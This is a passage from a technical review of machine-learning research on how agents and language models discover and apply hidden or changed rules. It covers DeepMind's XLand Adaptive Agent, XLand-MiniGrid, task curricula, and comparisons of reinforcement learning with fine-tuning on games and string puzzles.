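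Ning and colleagues stated the rules in the prompt for eight other games to find out whether the models had failed to discover the rules or failed to apply them. As a control, they used a prompt of the same length with general advice. The score comes from ARC-AGI-3 (covered in a later section) and compares how many actions the model and human players take. A model that needs twice as many actions as people on a level gets a quarter of the credit. The table gives scores on the first five levels, where 100 roughly means that the model solved them all as efficiently as people.

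| Model | No help | General advice | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus 5 plays almost perfectly once it has the rules, like the Alchemy agent that received the chemistry. The smaller Qwen model has trouble even with the rules, so teaching it to discover them wouldn't be enough.

The harness made a large difference too. On the private games, Opus 5 scored 30.6 without code and 68.1 with a harness that let it write and run programs. Some of the programs found the right path by trying several in the game. The score was still 55.3 without the levels where a program tried three or more paths in a single turn.

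Ning and colleagues also trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 22 games, far fewer than the task collections in the next section contain. It improved on new combinations of its training rules and on rules with no counterpart in training. On the private games, it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67, and its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. But both versions played with extended reasoning switched off, and the untrained model scored 6.4 with it on. Four other tests of rule-finding, such as deciphering codes, give better evidence that the training taught something useful. Both versions could reason at length in these tests, and the trained one scored 4.1 percentage points higher on average. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters didn't improve during the same training.

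People no longer have a clear lead in every game of this kind. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each of its games with unfamiliar rules. The best student beat Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemforge* and *Grapevine* but lost to it in *Redeye* and *Model Auditor*. In *Model Auditor*, the successful agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules and check their predictions. The top three students in each game seemed to explore more than the AI agents. After doing worse than before, these students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the agents. They were the best of a larger group, so an average player might not have done as well.

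## Very large task collections with hidden rules: XLand

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a collection of 25 billion tasks. By comparison, Ning and colleagues trained a language model on 22 games. DeepMind trained its agents from scratch, without any text or pictures. No network can memorise the answers to billions of tasks, so DeepMind hoped that an agent would learn a general way to find out what a new task requires.

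### How XLand builds a task

XLand is a simulated 3D world that the agent sees from a first-person view. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The world is the terrain and the starting positions of players and objects. The game gives each player a goal made from relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold", for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere". A player earns reward at every step where its goal is true.

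The 2021 agent trained on about 700,000 games and then had one attempt at each held-out task. It earned some reward on all but a few per cent of them, though this is a weak test because an agent passes by satisfying its goal for a moment. It scored nothing when it had to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, or when a physics bug put the object it needed out of reach. People couldn't have solved those tasks either.

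One hand-made task put the target on a ledge with no ramp, a layout the training generator could never produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a ramp, or may simply have a habit of moving objects around when it is stuck.

The physics was the same in all these tasks, and the agent always received its goal. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) varied the rules too, by adding production rules. When a production rule's condition becomes true, the objects named in the condition vanish and the new objects listed in the rule appear. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come within a metre of each other.

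A program generates the single-player tasks as follows:

1. It picks a goal at random, such as holding a black cube.
2. It adds a chain of one to four production rules that the player must trigger in sequence to get the objects in the goal.
3. It places the objects for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten distractors.
4. It adds dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only distractors.
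5. It hides some of the rules from the player, either whole or in part.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a task in a grid-world version of XLand. The player does not see any of the information in the following table.

| | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful rule | blue pyramid next to purple square | a red circle replaces both |
| Dead end | purple square next to yellow circle | the purple square is lost |
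| Goal | red circle next to green circle | reward |

There is no red circle at the start and only one purple square. If the player takes the square to the yellow circle first, no later move can make a red circle in that attempt. The player has to put the pyramid next to the square to make the red circle, then carry it to the green circle. On the first attempt, the player can only guess which pair to try. The next attempt starts with all the objects back on the grid, and a player who remembers what happened can avoid the yellow circle.

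### How the Adaptive Agent learns

Bauer and colleagues trained an agent called the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, by meta-reinforcement learning of the RL² kind, in which memory carries over between attempts. (They call a single attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", the reverse of the usage in this report.) Training works like this:

1. The agent gets a task and between one and six attempts at it. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds.
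2. At every step, the network receives the image, the goal, any visible rules, the time left, its previous action and the previous reward.
3. A Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its own activity from earlier steps, combines this input with what it has stored. The standard version reaches back 1,800 steps, enough for six attempts of the longest kind.
4. The network chooses an action. The training algorithm, Muesli, also trains it to predict rewards, returns and actions up to four steps ahead.

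Large transformers were hard to train this way from scratch, so Bauer and colleagues used distillation. They first trained a smaller teacher agent for 25 billion steps. For its first 4 billion steps, AdA chose its own actions, but training also pushed its action probabilities towards the teacher's. After that, it learned from reward alone. The single-player version had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, which took five weeks including the teacher's training.

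Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks. They divided its reward on the last attempt by the best reward of a copy trained on the test tasks, so a score of 1 means AdA did roughly as well as if it had practised on them. AdA's score rose with more attempts on more than 80 per cent of the tasks. With only one attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not reduced its zero-shot performance.

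One hand-made task resembles the example with the red circle. The player must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys those objects. In its early attempts, AdA tries out pairs of objects and sometimes destroys the ones it needs. Later it goes to the right objects more directly, and with eight attempts its score comes close to that of the practised copy.

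AdA doesn't plan its experiments around the number of attempts it has, though. It receives that number as input, but its score on the first attempt was the same whether it had one attempt or eight. A better player might use early attempts to gather information, even if it earned less reward on them. Training may have discouraged this because the reward from every attempt counted.

### Practising at the edge of ability

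Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn anything from. Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of choosing better ones. The simpler one compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. It accepts a task if that policy scores low, the agent hasn't mastered the task, and the agent's scores vary between attempts.

The other method is prioritised level replay, which scores each task by how much the agent seems to have left to learn. The score comes from errors in the predictions of the agent's value function V:

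error = | r + γ V(s′) − V(s) |

where r is the reward for a step from state s to state s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the agent expects 2 points from its current state. It takes a step, earns nothing, but sees the object it needs, and its prediction jumps to 5. Ignoring the discount, the error is 3. If the agent has mastered a task, its predictions are accurate and the errors are small. They are also small in a hopeless task, where it expects nothing and gets nothing. Large errors tend to come from tasks in between.

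For AdA, an archive holds the 1,000 tasks with the highest scores. Four times out of five, the method draws a new task from the pool and scores it, and if the score is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task replaces the old one. Otherwise the agent trains on a task from the archive. As Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Imagined Autocurricula*, the chance of choosing a task l mixes two priorities:

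P(l) = (1 − ρ) P_score(l) + ρ P_stale(l)

The first part favours tasks with high scores, and the second favours tasks the agent hasn't practised lately, whose scores may be out of date. AdA uses ρ = 0.2. It also counts only the errors in the last attempt, because errors in earlier attempts may just reflect exploration.

Both methods did far better than random sampling, on the first attempt and after several. Prioritised level replay beat the simpler filter, mainly when the agent had many attempts. Both methods started with simple tasks and moved to ones with more rules as the agent improved, although neither measures difficulty directly.

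Prediction error is an imperfect guide to what the agent can learn. It tends to grow as the agent earns more reward, and a task decided by luck would keep producing errors even after the agent had nothing left to learn. Güzel and colleagues used the same method to choose among Procgen scenes generated by a learned model of the game, and reported much better scores on held-out levels than earlier methods. Their system differed from those methods in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of replay.

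### Which other choices mattered

Bauer and colleagues changed one ingredient of AdA at a time. "Weights" in the table means weights in the transformer alone.

| Ingredient | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 200 million, 25 billion | more tasks gave higher scores, especially on the hardest tasks |
| Variety of terrain | one empty room, 4,000 worlds | in the room, networks with more than 42 million weights got worse; with many worlds, they improved up to at least 75 million |
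| Network size | 6 to 265 million weights | larger networks did better, especially with many attempts |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | longer memory did better |
| Memory type | recurrent, recurrent with attention, transformer | the plain recurrent network failed to adapt; the transformer did best |
| Teacher | with, without | without a teacher, a network of 265 million weights did much worse than one of 23 million; with a teacher, it did better |

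The larger network gained more from the extra tasks, so it had probably overfitted the smaller pool. The empty-room test suggests that the number of tasks alone doesn't determine whether larger networks help. Both pools had the same 50,000 games, and the room had 5,000 starting arrangements to make up for its lack of terrain, but larger networks helped only with the pool of varied worlds. The two sets of agents also had different teachers, which weakens this evidence.

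Attention lets a network look up particular moments from its past, while a plain recurrent network must compress its past into one fixed-size state. Adding attention to the recurrent network recovered most of the transformer's advantage. Longer memory helped even when a memory of 1,800 steps could already hold all five attempts, which took at most 1,500 steps. The transformer's longer reach is partly indirect, since old information has to pass through several layers, and the agent seems to use information more easily when it is stored directly.

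With total computation held equal, networks with about 57 million weights performed best and larger ones did worse, although longer memory still helped. Most comparisons used a single training run per version. Bauer and colleagues say the differences they report are much larger than the variation across five runs of one agent, where the standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04.

AdA also stopped learning sooner when it was trained with few attempts at each task. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained on up to 24 attempts, with a memory four times as long, kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

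### AdA and human players

One hundred people played 30 hand-made tasks after learning the controls and basic mechanics on 23 others. Because people remember tasks they have played, each player was given each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts at it. About 19 people played each combination of task and number of attempts. The median scores of people and AdA both rose with more attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply.

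This supports the claim that AdA adapts to a new task as quickly as people do. It doesn't show that AdA learned as quickly overall, because its training took 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play. The comparison of absolute scores is rough, since the human players reported that the game lagged.

People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In "Spacer tool", two objects must end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks, so AdA had little chance to learn to use an object as a tool like this. But AdA solved a task that people couldn't, which required combining eight objects on a narrow plateau without knocking any off.

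AdA also seems to have learned a shortcut. Two tasks were identical except that the player had to find a black cube on the left in one and a yellow cube on the right in the other. AdA did worse with the yellow cube when it had few attempts. Bauer and colleagues suspect that training had taught it to prefer black cubes or to turn left. A demonstration in the first attempt largely corrected this. Demonstrations also helped with tasks that needed one or two production rules, but when a solution needed three or more, AdA usually remembered only some of them.

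### An open version on a grid

XLand isn't public, and few laboratories could afford five weeks of training on DeepMind's hardware. According to *XLand-100B* (2024), which presents a large dataset for the same field, earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning mostly kept to very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones because of the cost. XLand-MiniGrid runs entirely on graphics processors, and an agent can train on it at about a million steps a second on one of them. (ARM-FM, where a language model writes out the stages of a task, used this grid too.)

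The agent sees a small area in front of it and can move, turn, pick up or put down an object, and open doors. It can carry only one object at a time. Ten colours and seven shapes give 70 kinds of object. The environment has these types of goal and rule:

| Type | Goal: reward when | Rule: something changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | the agent holds A | the agent holds A |
| Agent near object | the agent is next to A | the agent is next to A |
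| Two objects | A is next to B | A is next to B |
| Direction | A is on a given side of B or the agent | A is on a given side of B or the agent |
| Place | the agent is on tile A, or the agent or A is at a given position | – |

A ruleset is one goal with its rules and starting objects. The generator builds each ruleset as a tree, with the goal at the root and the rules for making its required objects below it. There are four benchmarks of a million rulesets each. In the easiest, "trivial", the objects for the goal are already on the grid. "Small", "medium" and "high" add at most one, two and three levels of rules, respectively, along with more dead ends.

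Nikulin and colleagues trained an RL² agent with a recurrent network and PPO. Unlike AdA, it was given neither the goal nor any of the rules. It had 25 attempts at each test task, and its performance was far from optimal, especially on the worst fifth of tasks. On "high" tasks, this was still true after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had. Even an agent that was given the goal and rules still failed on many tasks. After training on 65,536 "medium" tasks, it could solve simple new ones, but it scored close to zero on at least a fifth of the test tasks.

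Holding out rulesets at random tests an agent on new combinations of familiar goals, rules and objects. Nikulin and colleagues used a stricter split that removed whole types of goal from training. Their agent practised only holding an object, standing next to one and putting two objects together, and was then tested on the remaining types, such as putting one object directly above another. The generalisation gap was large on every benchmark, even "trivial". The agent had to discover these new primitives without instructions, and nothing in its training gave it a reason to search for a reward by, for example, standing on a particular square.

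### Goals the agent sets itself

In AdA's training, the designers' program supplied the goals. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, let the agent generate its own in a method called ULEE. One policy explores the grid looking for states that would be hard to reach again. A second policy practises reaching one of those states over several attempts. The difficulty of a goal is

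d = 1 − (success rate over the last K attempts)

If the second policy succeeds in three of the last five attempts, the difficulty is 0.4. Its early failures don't count, so a goal that takes some experimenting to work out can still be rated easy. AdA is likewise scored only on its last attempt. Measuring the difficulty of every candidate would take too long, so a third network predicts it. The method then picks goals of intermediate difficulty.

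By default, a goal is a particular count of each kind of object on the grid. Production rules change those counts, so pursuing such goals should teach the agent to trigger rules, although it never receives a reward from the designers' tasks. Pappalardo used 90 per cent of the rulesets for this practice and kept the rest for testing. The pretrained policy explored and adapted better than an agent trained from scratch, and outperformed one pretrained with DIAYN, an older method without designed rewards. The benefits extended to new goals, rules and room layouts. The tests used only "trivial" and "small", so they don't show whether ULEE would help with long chains of rules.

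### Describing the situation as a side task

In earlier work, predicting descriptions of small boards helped agents learn the patterns that people see in them. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar side task, STRAT, in XLand-MiniGrid. While learning with PPO, the network also predicted a short text stating the agent's position, the goal, the next subgoal, whether the last action had helped, and what the agent was carrying. The simulator supplied the correct text for training, but the policy never received it as input.

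Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with ordinary PPO on 60 tasks, 15 from each of four families, with ten runs per task.

| Family | What the agent must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | reach or hold an object already on the grid | both methods did well |
| Go-hold | make an object by walking to or picking up others, then reach or hold it | STRAT did better on every task |
| Beside | make an object in the same way, then put it beside another | both did poorly, but STRAT was clearly better on almost half |
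| Align | bring two objects together to make a third on the way to the goal | both failed |

The red circle example would belong to the last family. Nasir and colleagues point out that the agent gets no reward for aligning the first two objects, and that earlier work relied on a curriculum for such tasks.

On one Go-hold task, predicting text that gave only the goal and subgoal helped little, while predicting text about position and progress worked well. This is surprising, because the goal and subgoal are what the agent doesn't know. But these agents were scored on their training tasks, so the results are about faster learning and don't show that descriptions help with held-out rules.

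### Memory or a clock?

Researchers often compare agents with and without memory in this grid. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) examined one comparison that seemed to show clearly that memory helped. The agent had to pick up a red ball and ignore a green key on a 7-by-7 grid, seeing only a 5-by-5 area in front of it. On unseen maps, an agent with an LSTM succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a smaller network without memory. The LSTM agent did better in 29 of 30 pairs of runs and tied in the other.

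But an LSTM can also count steps. Each episode ended after 32 steps, and the reward for finding the ball fell with time, so the expected reward from the same view was higher early in an episode than late. A network that can't track the step number has to predict an average of the two, which makes its training signal less accurate. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained new agents for longer, gave some of them the current step number, and tested them on 64 new maps.

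| Network | Without step number | With step number |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | – |
| LSTM, memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| No memory, same size as the LSTM | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| No memory, a quarter of the size | 61.9% | 90.7% |
| Last four views only | – | 74.2% |

Erasing the LSTM's memory lowered its score by 28 points, so it depended on that memory, but supplying the step number alone restored 24 of those points. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 78 per cent of the difference between the smallest network and the LSTM to knowing the step number, 9 per cent to size, and 13 per cent to whatever else the LSTM does. A simple test could also recover the step number from the LSTM's internal state fairly accurately.

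The task was the same in every episode, so the agent had no hidden rules to discover and remember. The result doesn't imply that AdA uses its memory mostly to track time, because AdA receives the time left as an input, and counting steps within an attempt can't explain its improvement from one attempt to the next. The audit is more of a warning about studies where only the agent with memory can track time.

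It also shows that small studies can easily mislead. Detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points in final success took about 11 pairs of runs. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task would have taken 93 pairs, because replaying the same trained networks with different random actions changed the verdict for 8 of 30 LSTM runs.

### Is variety enough?

AdA's results are the best evidence here that training on a varied enough set of tasks can produce an agent that adapts to new ones. Its advantage over the 2021 agents in Alchemy is striking because they had also trained on many hidden sets of rules but hardly used the results of their experiments. Variety doesn't fully explain this advantage, though, because AdA did much worse when it trained on the same 25 billion tasks with a plain recurrent memory or with tasks chosen at random.

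AdA's generality is also narrower than the number of tasks suggests. XLand's rules allow at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, but they all combine four shapes, three colours and a few relations such as "touching" and "hold". The 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. Bauer and colleagues excluded from the test set every game and terrain used in training, so AdA couldn't have memorised the test tasks, but it had trained with all their components. The results are strong evidence that AdA generalises to new combinations, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of rule.

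The hand-made tasks were a harder test, and AdA handled most of them. Its failure with the spacer tool fits the view that an agent generalises only across the range of tasks its generator produces. The results on held-out goal types in XLand-MiniGrid also support this view, but more weakly, because that agent already did poorly on familiar goals. A stronger agent might search more broadly and show a smaller gap between familiar and held-out goals.

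XLand is closed, so other researchers can't settle the question by rerunning AdA with, say, every "touching" rule removed from training. The open grid has no other players, no complex terrain and no rules that produce several objects at once. The studies on it are also smaller. ULEE used the two easiest benchmarks, STRAT used 60 tasks, and the memory audit used one task. The trillion-step agent had more experience than AdA, but it had a plain recurrent network and no curriculum, so its poor results don't refute the case for variety. A fairer test would be to train an agent with AdA's kind of memory and task selection on the "high" benchmark, while holding out whole types of rule.

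## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: changed rules and new combinations

AdA started with random weights and learned only from XLand. A large language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If such a model succeeds on a new task, it may have learned how during pretraining. Researchers therefore study what reinforcement learning adds by inventing tasks that are unlikely to appear in the pretraining text, or by changing a rule between training and test.

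### Two ways to continue training

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model receives a problem, writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. The prompt is the observation, each token is an action, and the whole response is an episode. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training does not require worked solutions.

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. GRPO is a variant of PPO that needs no value function. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

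A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

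Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a worked answer y* to each problem x and minimises

loss = −log π(y* | x)

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, which is the same idea as behavioural cloning in robotics. It raises the probability of every token in the example answer, including tokens that have nothing to do with why the answer is correct. In reinforcement learning, a different route to the right answer earns the same reward. Rejection fine-tuning is a compromise in which the model writes its own answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest.

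### New card values and new direction words

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters. In their card game, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. The training prompts state that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, while the test prompts state that they count as 11, 12 and 13. Given a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the model can use 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 under the training rule, but needs something like 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 under the test rule.

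In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It chooses among compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks have a text-only version and a version with images.

Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or PPO, with the same amount of computation for each. The first four rows of the table show results under the changed rules, and the last two show results when the rules stay the same but the model's visual input changes.

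| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

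(The rows for direction words count correct steps, not completed routes.)

Fine-tuning lowered the score in every row, while reinforcement learning raised it. But the gains from reinforcement learning on new card values were small, and the model still failed on about 85 per cent of hands. The card-game results are stronger evidence that narrow fine-tuning damages a model's ability to follow a new rule than that reinforcement learning teaches the model to follow one.

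Some of the improvement also depended on feedback from the checking program, which the model could use to revise its answer. With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning raised the score on new card values by 6 points when the model had ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting point. Without any fine-tuning, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score, and every run failed. After too much fine-tuning, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

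### Why the fine-tuned models ignored the new rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalisation after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the training prompts. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore that statement and still answer correctly, much as the CoinRun agents could ignore the coin.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The moves in training were "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt assigned letters, numbers or symbols to the moves instead, the model solved none of the puzzles. The researchers then tested it on a version where the prompt assigned numbers to the moves but the game still accepted only the original words. The model solved 93 per cent of those puzzles, so it had kept its skill and was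 ignoring the instruction.

The remedy was to vary the rule during training. Each Sokoban prompt assigned four random words to the moves, and the card prompts gave several values for the picture cards. Some models also learned from worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table gives results for the Qwen model. The harder Sokoban puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, letters for moves | Sokoban, harder | Cards, as trained | Cards, values 11 to 13 | Five cards |
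|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the instruction, but didn't prepare it for harder puzzles or for card values above those in training. Worked reasoning helped with both. When the training data combined varied prompts with worked reasoning, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning in every column of the results table.

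That result still depended on reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned model was imitating worked reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. The comparison was also sometimes weak. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning solved only 43 per cent of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had practised, so it had little skill to transfer. On five-card hands, where the Llama model had learned the basic game well, reinforcement learning did better than the best fine-tuning (37 per cent against 23).

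Short experiments can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when models learn from long worked reasoning, their scores in other subjects first drop, then eventually rise above the original model's. Even training on solutions to a toy arithmetic game improved reasoning in other subjects. Poor data reduced the benefit, and weaker models copied the examples' wordiness but not their method. The claim that fine-tuning causes memorisation therefore holds for the short, uniform examples in the early comparison, but not in general.

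### A string puzzle with hidden functions

When a card's value changes, the model still needs the same skill, arithmetic. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model could learn to combine skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them names such as "func_16", so that the model couldn't guess from the name what a function did.

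Suppose f removes repeated neighbouring letters and g adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Starting from "tiheass", the model has to work out that

f(x) = "tiheas"

g(f(x)) = "tiheassaehit"

The order matters, since f(g(x)) would be "tiheasaehit". A problem of depth three applies another function to the result. For example, moving the first two letters to the end gives "heassaehitti".

Training had two stages:

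1. Llama-3.1-8B saw the code of single functions and wrote out their effects on sample strings. The researchers kept the correct answers, removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained. It had to memorise what each name meant.
2. The model practised either single functions or pairs, seeing only the names. This stage used one group of functions, and the test used the others.

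The model therefore knew every function in the test, but hadn't practised combining any of them. The table gives approximate accuracy on those functions.

| Second stage | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | 90% | under 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | – | 64% | 27% | 15% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | – | 15% | under 3% | – |

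Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions improved the model's accuracy on longer chains, which it had never practised. More practice with single functions did not improve this accuracy, and neither did rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs.

The models also made different mistakes depending on how they were trained. After rejection fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning on single functions, more than half the answers to depth-three problems ignored part of the chain. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

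Some of this skill transferred to Countdown, a game of making a target number from given numbers. A model that had learned the basics of both the string task and Countdown solved 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions raised this to 35 per cent, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely.

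The contrast with fine-tuning applies only to rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers. The model seldom got pairs right, so it had few examples of them to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a case where supervised examples of combinations accounted for most of the improvement. A model trained on them solved about 40 per cent of held-out string problems of depth four, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 per cent, even with twice as much training.

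### What the model needs to know first

*Select and Improve* (2026) found another case where reinforcement learning couldn't build on single skills alone. Its problems chain several calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

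The difference may come from how often the model succeeded by chance. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with pairs, which the model sometimes got right. If every answer to a longer chain is wrong, GRPO provides no learning signal.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, describe this condition mathematically. Take some step of reasoning, such as passing the first function's result to the second. Let p be the share of attempts that contain the step, s₁ the success rate with it, s₀ the success rate without it, and s the overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the share containing the step is higher than p by

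p (1 − p) (s₁ − s₀) / s

If 10 per cent of attempts contain the step, and the step raises the success rate from 5 to 50 per cent, then the overall success rate, s, is 9.5 per cent. The step occurs in 53 per cent of the successful attempts, so rewarding them makes it much more common. If no attempts contain the step (p = 0), rewarding the successful ones does not make it more common.

Kong and colleagues distinguish skills, such as a single string function, from routing, which determines where each result goes. A worked example shows both at once, so a model that imitates it may not learn to separate them. Trying variations and seeing which succeed can help the model separate them.

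Their experiments trained models on chains of three string functions and tested them on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on chains taught the single functions as effectively as direct practice did, and also improved performance on new chains. When the researchers left a function or a routing pattern out of this training, later practice on it alone didn't repair the weakness. The model had to practise chains that used it. Results were best when the fine-tuning examples covered all the skills and routing patterns in chains, and reinforcement learning then used mostly different combinations.

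Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, seem to recommend the opposite, teaching skills separately first. Their questions are about invented people, such as the occupation of a magazine chief editor's business partner. To answer, the model has to read one fact in the prompt and recall another from its training. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B either on these two skills separately or on questions that combined them, then tested it on combined questions.

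| Fine-tuning | Familiar chain of relations | New chain of familiar relations | Chain with an unseen relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and recall separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Fine-tuning scored 76 per cent on new combinations of familiar relations and 18 per cent on questions containing a relation that was absent from the training questions. The paper presents the 18 per cent as evidence that fine-tuning memorises, but those questions test an unseen primitive.

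In all three columns, reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled the scores of the models trained on separate skills. On unseen relations, these models scored more than twice as high as models that had more fine-tuning on the same questions. Models that had started with combined questions gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and models that had learned only reading or only recall didn't generalise well afterwards.

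This result disagrees less with Kong and colleagues than it seems to. The "atomic" questions already chained two to five facts, all from the prompt or all from memory, so the model had practised following a chain and only combining the two sources was new. Both studies also used combined problems during reinforcement learning, as did the navigation agents that learned single words before pairs.

Reinforcement learning on separate skills alone often fails to prepare models for tasks that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often solved more than 69 per cent of problems that needed one skill, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising separate skills may not be enough for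 combined tasks, and that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills. It recommends training tool-using models on whole workflows, where the result of one step determines the next.

### Which combinations remain hard

The combined problems in *OMEGA* often required a new plan. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that programs can be easier to combine. Its model, which had 4 billion parameters, had to write a program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The model trained on six types of problem, including a rotating ball, a moving container, gravity and several balls at once.

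After training, 60 to 70 per cent of the model's programs passed all the tests on unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before. Sun and colleagues think this is because a programmer can often merge two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new method. The improvement also extended to slightly harder versions of the training problems, but the pass rate fell to single digits on the hardest.

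The model still scored near zero on what the researchers call qualitatively new dynamics, such as a ball that bounces straight up and down forever. A fully general simulator should handle this, because the laws of motion are the same. The programs may have approximated the motion well for typical starting conditions but poorly for special cases.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of combinations more closely by training Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Ordinary Countdown datasets contain far too many simple sums, because a random generator can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. The researchers therefore generated roughly equal numbers of puzzles for each pattern.

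One experiment removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from training. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number one. Before reinforcement learning, it could already write such expressions, but it very rarely wrote one that solved the given puzzle. Reinforcement learning mainly taught it when to use them.

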